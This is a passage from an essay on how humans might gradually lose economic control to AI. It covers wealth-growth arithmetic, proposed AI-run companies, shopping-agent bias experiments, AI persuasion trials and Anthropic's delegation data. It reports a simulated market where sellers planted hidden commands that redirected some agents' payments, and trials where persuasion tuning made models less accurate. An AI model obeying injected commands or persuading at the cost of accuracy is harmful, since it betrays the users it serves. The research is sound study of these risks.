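Kulveit and colleagues suggest another route, in which firms stop maintaining the infrastructure that people need because AI customers are more profitable. This also requires human buyers to be poor compared with the cost of its upkeep.

### If wages disappear, who gets the income?

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agreed that people would stop earning wages. But he argued that if AI systems didn't earn wages either, all income would come from capital, which people own. They wouldn't need to understand the new economy, because AI could invest for them. He also saw no reason why competition would favour AI systems that owned their own capital. An owner who told her AI to make as much money as possible and never checked on it would be as competitive as a company with no owner, and she would keep the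 proceeds.

Davidson also thought that if AI systems did earn wages, they might earn barely enough to keep running. For example, if an AI worker earned $3 an hour and spent $1 an hour renting its computer, making more copies would be profitable until there were so many that the wage fell to about $1. The workers would then have nothing left to save, and the owners of the computers would collect the rent. If AI wages stayed high, Davidson thought governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

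This is hard to reconcile with Millidge's leaks, in which AI agents keep a surplus. Whether they keep one depends on how easily one agent can replace another. Identical copies would compete away any surplus, but an agent that knew a better way to run a mill could keep some of what it earned. A commenter on Davidson's essay objected that his reasoning would also prove that companies can't grow, because competition should push their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies get ahead and stay ahead. Davidson accepted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but thought they might come close.

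He was more worried about power becoming concentrated in a few people, since only a small fraction of humanity owns much capital. He guessed that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, was about ten times as likely as all humans losing power after developers had solved alignment. He argued that a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, and that they would have AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose everything. He couldn't see why they would keep competing until that happened.

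To spread ownership, he suggested that governments tax AI, give everyone some of the money and require them to invest it. People could spend the returns but not the original sum, so the government wouldn't have to vote on new payments every year. Someone with $400,000 invested at 5%, for example, would have $20,000 a year.

Davidson also thought handing decisions to AI could be good. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that cared about their interests might run their affairs better than they do. In that case, they would lose operating control but get more of what they wanted.

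### Income in the king's name

In a reply in the comments, Kulveit shared Millidge's doubt that investors could keep up with a rapidly changing economy. He added that property has value only while a state protects it, and that someone can receive income on paper without controlling it. His example was HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from offices that collected customs for the Crown from about the thirteenth century. At first the monarch had a lot of influence over these taxes and could spend the revenue. The authority still collects taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer decides what they are or where the money goes. The human owners of an AI-run fund could lose control of their income in much the same way.

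Another commenter objected that English kings hadn't lost their power so quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings had good reason to give way. The commenter thought this looked more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of control. This history suggests that owners notice when somebody starts to take their power, and that some resist. But it still supports Kulveit's narrower claim that a title can survive for centuries after the power has gone.

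Davidson answered that people wouldn't be limited to index funds, because AI advisers could look for promising new companies, as venture capitalists do for their clients. He argued that the advisers would fail to do so only if badly misaligned. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the law can limit even a good adviser, since most people in the US and Canada couldn't legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. But as others in the discussion noted, such rules apply to AI systems at least as strictly. They mainly help the people who are allowed to invest, so they are better evidence for Davidson's worry about concentration.

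Davidson also asked why property rights would matter more than they do today, when the whole economy already depends on them. The co-author replied that someone who loses her savings can still work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right. If a government seizes a person's investments, she loses a fifth of her income if she earns $40,000 from work and $10,000 from investments, but all of it if the full $50,000 comes from investments.

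Governments might also have less reason to protect their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future to states that live on oil revenue and don't depend much on their citizens' taxes. If a government taxed AI companies and paid its citizens, they would depend on it for income without being a source of its revenue. Davidson's compulsory investments would reduce this dependence, though a later government could change the law and take the investments.

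Another co-author thought people might knowingly give up control. A rich person could accept a deal in which AI made her powerful for a hundred years and then took over her assets. Rivals who refused such deals might fall behind. Firms might also use poorly aligned AI because a better-aligned version was slower or more expensive.

Davidson counted these cases as misalignment and agreed that competition might push people to hand control to AI that didn't serve them well. By this point the two sides agreed on more than their first statements suggest, but they still disagreed about how well aligned AI has to be. Davidson thought people would mostly be safe if AI did what its developers wanted and handled conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. Kulveit thought people could lose power anyway, because an AI system might faithfully serve a company or a government instead of any particular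 person in it.

### Living like retirees

Commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, questioned whether a loss of relative power would be so bad. He also used the example of the aristocracy. Aristocrats became less powerful, but many of them didn't become poorer, and most other people's lives improved. In the same way, AI systems could become more powerful than people while both benefit from trading with each other. Barnett added that AI systems might have interests that matter morally, in which case their gains would count too.

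He compared people in this future to retirees, who can live comfortably without working because the law protects their savings. Almost everyone already depends on this kind of protection. The rest of society could easily overpower any one person and take her possessions, but it usually doesn't, because laws and institutions prevent it.

Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what would make such laws binding on AI systems far more intelligent than people. Chimpanzees couldn't have kept humans out of their forests by passing a law. The comparison is a little unfair, because people would write the first laws and build the first AI systems, and chimpanzees did neither. But Barnett doesn't mention that the workers who support retirees have parents and expect to grow old themselves. AI systems wouldn't expect to become human, so they would need some other reason to keep respecting human property.

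Turner also asked whether AI systems would earn higher returns than people and eventually own all the capital. If they own nothing to begin with, the answer is no, because nothing growing at 20% a year is still nothing. If they own 1% of all wealth, their share can grow. Suppose their wealth increases by 10% a year and people's by 7%. People start with 99 times as much, so AI systems catch up after:

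ln(99) ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.07) ≈ 166 years

If AI wealth grows by 20% a year instead, it takes only about 40 years.

Barnett's point holds in this calculation, at least for a while. When AI systems catch up, people are about 15 times as rich as at the start in the 40-year case and about 75,000 times as rich in the 166-year case. But another 20 years in the 40-year case would reduce the human share of wealth to about 9%. If spending followed wealth and the energy supply was still fixed, people would again be in the situation shown in the second row of the energy table, even though they were nearly 60 times as rich as at the start.

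AI wealth could grow faster than human wealth if it were held in a fund that spent nothing on consumption. Critch's companies that reinvest nearly everything have the same advantage. If everyone earns 10% a year and people spend 3% of their wealth each year, their wealth grows by 7% and the fund's by 10%. Superhuman skill at investing might not be enough to make AI wealth grow faster, because people could hire the same AI to invest for them.

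A 30% tax on the fund's return would reduce its growth from 10% to 7% and keep its share of wealth at 1% forever. If the fund earned 20%, the tax would have to be 65%. This supports Davidson's view that governments could solve the problem with taxes, provided they were still willing and able to collect them.

One of Davidson's critics expected that to be as hard as taxing companies, because AI systems could blur the line between their own consumption and business spending. Davidson agreed that blurring that line would let them avoid the tax.

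### How AI systems could get the first 1%

In a later discussion, Kulveit gave an example in which people lose control of wealth even though no AI system misbehaves. A rich philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge of it, because he thinks human trustees would be less reliable. The foundation keeps the rights to its discoveries and reinvests what they earn. If the founder later changes his mind, he can no longer do anything about it.

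The foundation resembles Alexander's automated charity for mathematics, except that it can grow. It began with a human wish, but its revocability is zero because no living person can change its spending or claim its income. If it owned 1% of the world's wealth and reinvested everything, its wealth would equal humanity's in 166 years, as with the fund above. A law requiring it to give people 3% of its assets each year would stop its share from growing.

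Davidson's argument that competition doesn't require AI to own capital is good, but it doesn't cover this case, because the philanthropist isn't trying to compete. A few such gifts could start the process. How large it became would then depend on whether the law allowed such organisations and whether governments taxed them or limited their growth.

### The law at the end of 2026

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four US states that explicitly prohibit legal personhood for AI. A Missouri bill would go further by preventing AI from owning property or serving as a manager or director of a company. It would also make owners or users responsible for any harm their AI caused (KBIA, *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*, 2026).

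The sponsors of these bills seem more concerned with blame than with who will own the economy. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard proposed a ban on AI personhood so that companies couldn't avoid responsibility for accidents by blaming their AI. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reported him as saying that AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

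A company might get around such bans, because it is already a legal person and can own property in its own name. In *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law*, Gervais and Nay (2023) pointed out that several states don't require people to oversee a limited liability company (LLC). In some states, an LLC can exist without any owners, for example after they have all died. An AI system could then run a company that belonged to nobody. Gervais and Nay added that if just one state allowed AI-operated LLCs, those companies could do business across the country under a legal principle called the internal affairs doctrine.

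Delaware may become that state. In mid-2026, its secretary of state and Nay announced a proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. Nay's company, Norm AI, turns laws and regulations into a form that AI systems can use. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that an AIC could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. An AI agent would manage it, and it would need no directors, executives or employees.

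The AIC would, however, need a member, roughly equivalent to a shareholder, which could be a person or another company. The AI agent would have operating control of the AIC's property, but the member would own the AIC. If the member was human, AI would still own nothing for the purposes of the wealth calculation. If the member was a company, the answer would depend on who owned that company. Unless the final law ruled it out, two AICs could be each other's only member, and neither would have a human owner.

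The draft also allows AICs that don't seek profit, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. A philanthropist could presumably use one to set up something like Kulveit's foundation, but the AIC would still have a member and so be less independent than a foundation that answered to nobody.

Most of the public argument has been about the member's limited liability. The member would have to give the AIC enough capital, but would not be responsible for its debts beyond that except in cases such as fraud. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the plan could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless actions. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reported that he also warned of possible federal legislation. Delaware's secretary of state says the aim is to define who is liable and denies trying to shield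 anyone.

A paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank describes how owners could exploit limited liability. According to its abstract, in Solum (2026), *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business into many of them and put very little money in each. If an owner divided $2 million equally among 100 entities, an accident at one would put only $20,000 at risk. Many of the entities might also run on the same AI model, so one defect could cause accidents at all of them at once.

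Delaware plans to begin with a trial. Officials would decide which AICs to admit, and each AIC would have to keep a log of what its AI did and tell business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous company. The law would bar AICs from banking and would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it. In early December 2026 the proposal was still pending, with the legislature due to return in January.

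Argentina's plan sounds bolder but keeps people more involved. In June 2026 President Javier Milei announced a bill to create what he called non-human corporations. An "automated company" could operate without employees, but a human administrator would have to supervise it, and the company would be liable for damage its AI caused, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. The company would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. The bill was still in committee in late September, according to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*.

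Hoel and Aguirre want the law to require that natural persons (humans) control AI systems. They fear that companies made up only of machines would cause people to lose power. A requirement for human owners would prevent two AICs from owning each other, but it wouldn't ensure that the owners understood or directed what their companies did, since one person could own a thousand AICs and know very little about any of them.

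Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, but they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it, and countries with strict rules may fall behind countries without them. Delaware already has a financial reason to be permissive, because it gets about a third of its revenue from companies incorporated there, and Texas and Nevada have been trying to attract those companies. Fasken reports that Delaware's secretary of state has said the income AICs could bring in is part of the reason for the proposal.

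## From late 2025: whether prices still follow human wants when AI chooses and persuades

Even if people own everything, they steer the economy only when they spend their money on things they want. A shopping agent might misjudge what its user wants, and an AI system that talks to people every day might change what they want. Defenders of the preference argument have replies to both worries, and researchers have now tested how well AI agents shop and how much AI can persuade people.

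### What customers pay AI companies for

In November 2025 Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, complained that discussions of AGI neglect demand. He wrote that people focus on research and ever larger models, and so imagine AI systems doing things for their own sake while humans lose all influence. In his view, AI systems are "pulled and shaped by downstream demand, cost constraints, and efficiency needs". The New Savanna blog post *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025) reproduces the passage and attributes it to Krier. The attribution looks right, because the passage cites an earlier post from Krier's account as the writer's own.

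On this view, AI companies build what customers will pay for. Krier expects that to mean many specialised systems of different sizes. In the podcast interview *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he told Benzell and Fradkin that using the most expensive model for every small task would be wasteful. He also thought that much of what a business knows is local and unwritten, so software close to the customer can serve them better. He isn't certain about any of this. In a September 2025 post quoted by New Savanna (2025), he called it "not impossible" that AI systems will resemble a separate species with its own goals, though he had become much less sure that they will.

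The argument gives good reason to doubt that companies will build AI systems nobody pays for, but weaker reason to expect AI to serve consumers, because many of AI's customers are sellers. Downstream demand also includes a shoe company paying for AI that is good at persuading people to buy more of its shoes.

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay replying to Krier, doubts that markets will be a useful way to think about advanced AI. People need prices and contracts because they can't read one another's minds or copy one another's skills. AI systems might be able to share what they learn by copying the numbers that store it, and then merge into one system that, like a brain, has no use for internal trade. Commenters objected that systems doing different jobs would still need different information, and that one system might not be able to hold it all.

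Even if the essay is right about this, a unified AI system could still depend on customers. Large companies do most things internally without prices, but they go out of business if nobody buys from them. The more serious problem for Krier is that unhappy customers would have no rival system to switch to.

### Agents that speak for people

Shahidi and colleagues also start from human demand. In slides presented in September 2025, one of them, John Horton, explicitly assumed that even with transformative AI, humans will still have wants and will use markets to satisfy some of them as efficiently as they can. As a counterexample, he mentioned an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about going out to buy envelopes, since someone who enjoys the errand has no reason to send an agent. Horton concluded that in future people will buy their own envelopes only because they want to.

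Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could make prices follow wants more closely. An agent can read every review and compare every phone contract, so a company would earn less by confusing its customers and more by improving its product. Agents might also notice wants that people haven't put into words. If a buyer keeps preferring houses with large windows near parks, her agent could point out that she seems to care about light and green space.

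In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines AI agents bargaining over things that have no price today. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining took little time and money. It usually takes too much of both, so a delivery truck can drive past the home of a child with asthma without paying for the fumes. In Krier's example, the family's agent announces a price for entering the street, and the truck's agent decides whether to pay it or take another route.

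Suppose, using invented numbers, that the detour would cost the truck $4. If 20 households each ask for 30 cents, driving through would cost $6, so the truck takes the detour. If only 10 households ask, the truck pays them $3 and drives through. The route now depends on how much the residents mind, which it didn't before. Krier adds that the agents of 10,000 residents could form a group almost instantly to bargain with a factory.

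But these prices would still give more weight to people with more money. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might accept a low price for the right to pollute his land because he needs cash. He suggests that the public could pay for basic agents, and that communities could settle some questions by equal votes instead of bids. Voting would help with whatever voters took out of the market, but Ana's agent would still have nine times as much to spend as Ben's on everything else.

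### A thousand shopping agents

All this assumes that agents know what their users want. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes two harms that can follow when they don't. First, people can get things that suit them less well than something else at the same price. Second, the mistakes can add up and move prices, so that prices no longer reflect what people want most. Hadfield and Koh rule out the second harm when buyers are small and their agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

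For example, suppose 1,000 people each send an agent to buy a desk lamp, and shops have 400 lamps. These people value a lamp at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100, so 10 of them drop out each time the price rises by a dollar. At $60, 400 people would still buy one.

Now suppose each agent misjudges its user by $10, and is equally likely to guess too high or too low. Of the 100 people who value a lamp at $50 to $60, about 50 get one they shouldn't have bought. Of the 100 who value it at $60 to $70, about 50 don't get one. These mistakes cancel, so the price stays close to $60. But 50 lamps go to people who value them at $55 on average instead of $65, a loss of $500.

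Next, suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, which overrates lamps by $10. At $60, 500 agents now try to buy, so the price rises to $70, where only 400 still do. The people who value lamps most still get them, but together they pay $4,000 more.

| Agents' mistakes | Price | Who gets the lamps | Loss to shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | The 400 who value them most | None |
| Independent, $10 too high or too low | About $60 | 50 lamps go to the wrong people | $500 |
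| Shared, $10 too high | $70 | The 400 who value them most | $4,000 |

At first the $4,000 only moves from shoppers to lamp sellers. Waste begins when manufacturers respond to the higher price. A factory that can make extra lamps for $65 each makes none when the price is $60. At $70 it makes 50, which brings the price down to $65. The buyers of these lamps value them at only $57.50 on average, so the average lamp costs $7.50 more to make than it is worth to its buyer. In Menger's account, the factory's steel gets its value from what buyers want, but here part of that value comes from a software error.

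Mistakes that average zero can still distort prices when agents share a model. If the model is equally likely to overrate or underrate lamps by $10, the price will be either $70 or $50 instead of $60. A single large buyer's mistake can have the same effect. If a hotel chain's agent orders 100 lamps by mistake, that order alone raises the price to $70.

Mistakes can also benefit shoppers. If every agent underrates lamps by $10, the same 400 people get them for $50 and save $4,000, at least until manufacturers cut production. Hadfield and Koh cite research by Dai and Koh in which lower prices leave consumers better off even after accounting for the bad purchases. But sellers use AI too, and Hadfield and Koh describe pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners. Prices in such a market could be misleading even if shopping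 agents made no mistakes.

### What the agents bought

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested whether agents that run on the same model share the same biases. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products, based on real Amazon listings, in two rows of four. They asked AI agents to choose a good product for a typical person, in categories from toothpaste to washing machines. They made 500 versions of each category's page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to measure how each affected the agents' choices.

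Different models bought different things. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a particular Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. If 1,000 shoppers switched from the first model to one of the others, sales of that watch would fall from about 450 to 250 without any change in what the shoppers wanted. The agents never bought certain brands of stapler.

In other ways the agents shopped sensibly. All three models preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed, and they reacted to price about as strongly as human shoppers do. But they also cared where a product was on the page. To measure this, Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard model of choice in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a product's score, and the chance of choosing a product is proportional to e raised to its score. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the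 top row adds 1.224, and the price subtracts 1.623 times its logarithm. A product that moves up from the bottom row can therefore multiply its price by

e^(1.224 ÷ 1.623) ≈ 2.1

and remain just as likely to sell. The first three rows below are for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being chosen with an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
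| Chance with a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chance with a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| What a $20 product could charge after moving to the top row | $43 | $38 | $23 |

GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, so those biases might partly cancel if shoppers used a mixture of models. The preference for the top row would not cancel, because all three models shared it. The biases could also change suddenly, as when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version and the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

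Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, but telling them to put price first made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by badges. The agents originally had no information about what their users wanted, so the experiment mostly shows how agents choose when a user says very little. It doesn't show that agents are worse than people, because position and badges influence people too, and Allouah and colleagues didn't run the same test on human shoppers.

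A simpler test had a right answer, because the products were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o more than 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 missed small discounts about 9% of the time. The newest models tested made almost no mistakes when a user specified a budget, colour or brand.

Sellers could take advantage of the agents' preferences. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The rewrite had no clear effect in three quarters of cases, but the average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points of market share, depending on which model was shopping. One phone cover gained 23.6 points from the new description alone.

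### When the sellers are agents too

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market with AI agents on both sides. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants or building contractors among 300 businesses, whose agents answered questions and made offers. Each customer wanted certain items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase was worth twice the items' average price if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise.

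For example, if a meal costs $20 on average, the right one is worth $40 to the customer. An agent that gets it for $18 leaves the customer $22 better off. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer wanted, the customer is $18 worse off.

When the researchers gave each agent the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the leading companies' models still beat a shopper who bought the cheapest matching items without checking the extras. This supports the hope of Shahidi and colleagues that agents can find out things people wouldn't bother to ask.

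More options made the results worse, though. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A shared mistake like this changes what businesses produce. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from a faster computer than from better food, even though no diner had asked for a quicker reply. The mistake may be easy to fix, since a marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together.

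Some businesses tried to cheat with fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hidden commands telling the agent what to buy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two smaller models often didn't, and the hidden commands could redirect all of these models' payments to the cheating business.

Companies have released much stronger models since these experiments, and the new models probably miss slightly lower prices much less often. Better models should reduce the first harm that Hadfield and Koh describe, but they may do less about the second, because users of the same model will still share its remaining mistakes.

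### Parents and children

The discussion so far has assumed that shoppers know what they want, and the question has been whether their agents know it too. In February 2026 Kulveit argued that this assumption may be the wrong starting point. Economists usually treat people's preferences as fairly stable and leave their origins to other fields. He thought this would stop being reasonable once AI systems were much more capable than people.

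He compared people in that position to a five-year-old whose parents can usually change her preferences. Sometimes they use pressure or tricks, but often they only need to point out a consequence or let her try something new. She also tends to absorb their religion and their feelings about their country. Adults understand the world so much better than she does that they could easily exploit her. The law protects her from some kinds of influence but not others, such as attempts to change what she likes to eat.

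Kulveit suggested that adults might need similar protection from AI. If so, he argued, economists couldn't start from the usual liberal assumption that people are the best judges of what they want. One commenter thought this went too far, since many countries already restrict addictive products and are still broadly liberal. In the commenter's view, these countries might need to protect people in more areas of life, but they wouldn't have to give up free choice elsewhere.

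The comparison shows that influence doesn't require lying. A parent who takes a child to the sea for the first time may create a lifelong wish to swim, and nobody would call that manipulation. But it is less clear who the parents would be. Most parents love their children and don't earn anything from their tastes, whereas a company might earn a great deal from its users' tastes. Children can also reject their parents' influence when they grow up, as many do with religion.

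Some of this influence may already be happening before people shop. In *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world*, a 2026 lecture from the Australian Treasury, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh said that people who once read reviews to decide which trainers to buy might now ask a chatbot whether to buy trainers at all or spend the money on a night out with friends. He cited a survey in which 74% of customers in the Asia-Pacific region said they had used AI tools to find, track or learn about products. Leigh concluded that when people form their preferences with AI, their choices are less reliable evidence of what is good for them.

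### How far AI can persuade

Trials of AI persuasion have found real effects, but far weaker ones than a parent's influence over a small child. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at first. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

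Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made much less difference. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

People with firm loyalties were harder to persuade. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This effect was small, but roughly four times the measured effect of video advertisements in earlier presidential elections.

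Some effects last longer. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,200 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. The AI gave them accurate evidence, so persuasion can also leave people better informed.

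How long effects last matters a great deal for an assistant that someone uses for years. Suppose one conversation a month moves a person by 10 points, and each month 60% of whatever has built up fades. The total effect then levels off at

10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

But if 60% of each conversation's effect fades in the first month and the rest is permanent, the person shifts permanently by 4 points a month, or 48 in a year. A trial that measures people only once, after a month, can't distinguish these two cases.

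The trials also measured opinions, mostly about politics, rather than purchases. They may exaggerate AI's influence because participants had agreed to have the conversation, while a shopper can close the window. They may also understate it because participants had no history with the chatbot and no particular reason to trust it.

Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. On this evidence, AI can't do that to any particular person. But a company with a million customers doesn't need to know what each one will do. If it can reliably raise the average amount they will pay by 5%, it can plan production around wants it expects to create.

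### Whether people would switch

Krier answers that users will abandon AI that doesn't serve them. He expects competition to be the main reason agents are loyal, because switching will be very easy and people will quickly identify "parasitic agents".

This is probably right about agents that are obviously bad. A user will notice if her agent keeps ordering the wrong size of shoe, but she is less likely to notice that it always accepts the first offer. If it overpays by 2% on the $20,000 she spends through it each year, she loses $400, yet each purchase looks reasonable. She would have to repeat the shopping with another agent to find out that she had overpaid.

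Other people could do that for her. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that would show how each model responds to price, position and badges. A consumer group could run such tests cheaply and repeat them after every update. It could also check whether an agent favours the company that supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues warn that a shopping platform's own agents may steer buyers towards whatever suits the platform. In this respect they prefer agents that users bring with them, though they expect platforms might block those agents. They also think some agents will be free and make money from advertising.

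Switching agents may also be harder than Krier expects. His ideal agent learns about its user over years of conversation, so a new one would serve her worse until it caught up. This would be much less of a problem if she could take her history with her, as Shahidi and colleagues imagine for agents that work across many sites.

Competition is less effective against agents that change what people want. Suppose an assistant spends a year encouraging a user's interest in expensive watches, then finds her an excellent one at a fair price. The purchase would score well on a dashboard, and she would be happy with it. If she compared her assistant with a rival, she would judge both by how well they helped her buy watches. A friend might remember that she used to spend the money on travel and wonder what had happened, but she could reasonably reply that people's tastes change.

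## 2025 and 2026: how much firms and buyers have handed to AI

According to the competition argument, firms will leave more and more decisions to AI, while according to the preference argument, they will still need human buyers for whatever they make. By late 2026 there was evidence on both predictions. Much of what is known about delegation comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic can see how customers use its own products but not its rivals', and it gains if people trust AI with more work.

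### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them by who had made them. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change.

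By that count, the software has most of the operating control. But a customer who tells a builder only where to put a wall also hands over most of the decisions, and usually still gets the wall they wanted.

Experts delegated more than novices did. One instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Sessions by people with at least intermediate skill were also about twice as likely as novices' sessions to end in a verifiable success. So far, the people who hand over the most work seem to be those best able to judge its quality. The study leaves out sessions that run without a person, which make up a substantial share of use and presumably involve the most delegation.

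Claude Code normally asks permission before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users turned these requests off completely in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used Claude Code 750 times turned them off in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving every step to watching for trouble. A firm would do roughly the same if review cost more than it saved on most steps but not on all of them.

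The longest 0.1% of stretches that Anthropic's models worked without interruption grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened a little. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The long stretches didn't jump in length when Anthropic released better models, so Anthropic concluded that its models could already work more independently than people let them. Competition hadn't yet forced users to delegate everything they could.

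The same study sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex. There is little support in these figures for the expectation that people will keep the difficult decisions for themselves, though complex tasks aren't always the ones where mistakes do the most harm.

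Being able to undo an agent's actions also doesn't mean a firm can revoke the agent's role. For example, an engineer may be able to delete any line of code an agent wrote but still be unable to maintain the program without the agent.

Delegation hasn't risen steadily either. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a whole task had gone up from 27% to 39%. But the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its models, found that collaborative use increased slightly in February 2026, both in chat and among developers who build on Claude (Anthropic, 2026). The news site The Decoder noted that experienced users were less likely to give Claude an instruction and leave it to do the job.

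Product design seems to have a large effect on how much autonomy users give AI. For the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) compared people who produced blog posts in different products. The median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but a single prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users gave the AI more autonomy for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared, and on average a gap remained when both groups used the same model. An owner might therefore give up operating control just by switching to a product that asks fewer questions.

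### Inside an AI company

AI companies have probably gone furthest in handing work to AI. In an August 2025 survey, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers typically thought they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work (Shibu 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). By March 2026, AI agents were working more hours at the company than people were. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which describes an Anthropic staff report from October 2026, adds that by August the agents that employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees themselves. In research teams the ratio was 19 to one.

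Figures for the share of code that AI writes are less reliable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it had reached 90% at his company, then narrowed the claim to some of its teams, according to the website The State of AI. The staff report allows a rough check. The number of code changes per engineer rose 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026. Even if people wrote all the code in December and kept up that pace by hand, AI would have produced about 80% of the changes in May (4.1 ÷ 5.1). This estimate assumes that engineers weren't working much faster by hand, and it counts a small correction the same as a large new feature.

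AI can write most of the code while people still make most of the important decisions. In interactive sessions, agents spend around 80% of the time waiting for a person to give instructions or check something. This is evidence that people still have some operating control, and that their attention now slows the work down. A firm that needed less of that attention would get more done, which is the pressure the competition argument describes.

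The report estimates that an engineering or research employee would need 424 hours a week to read everything their interactive AI sessions produce, so 40 hours of reading would cover about 9%. Employees can run tests and look at samples instead. The report found no significant difference in quality between AI-written and human-written code, at least on measures such as how often somebody later deleted it.

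Ownership hasn't changed, since the agents own no part of Anthropic. Revocability is harder to judge. The company could switch off its agents tomorrow, but its staff would lose helpers that work several times as many hours as they do. Junior employees' share of technical hires has also fallen from 27% to 9%. Anthropic still has many engineers who learned to program before the agents arrived, so the loss of experience that Catalini and colleagues modelled would take years to show.

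### Ordinary firms

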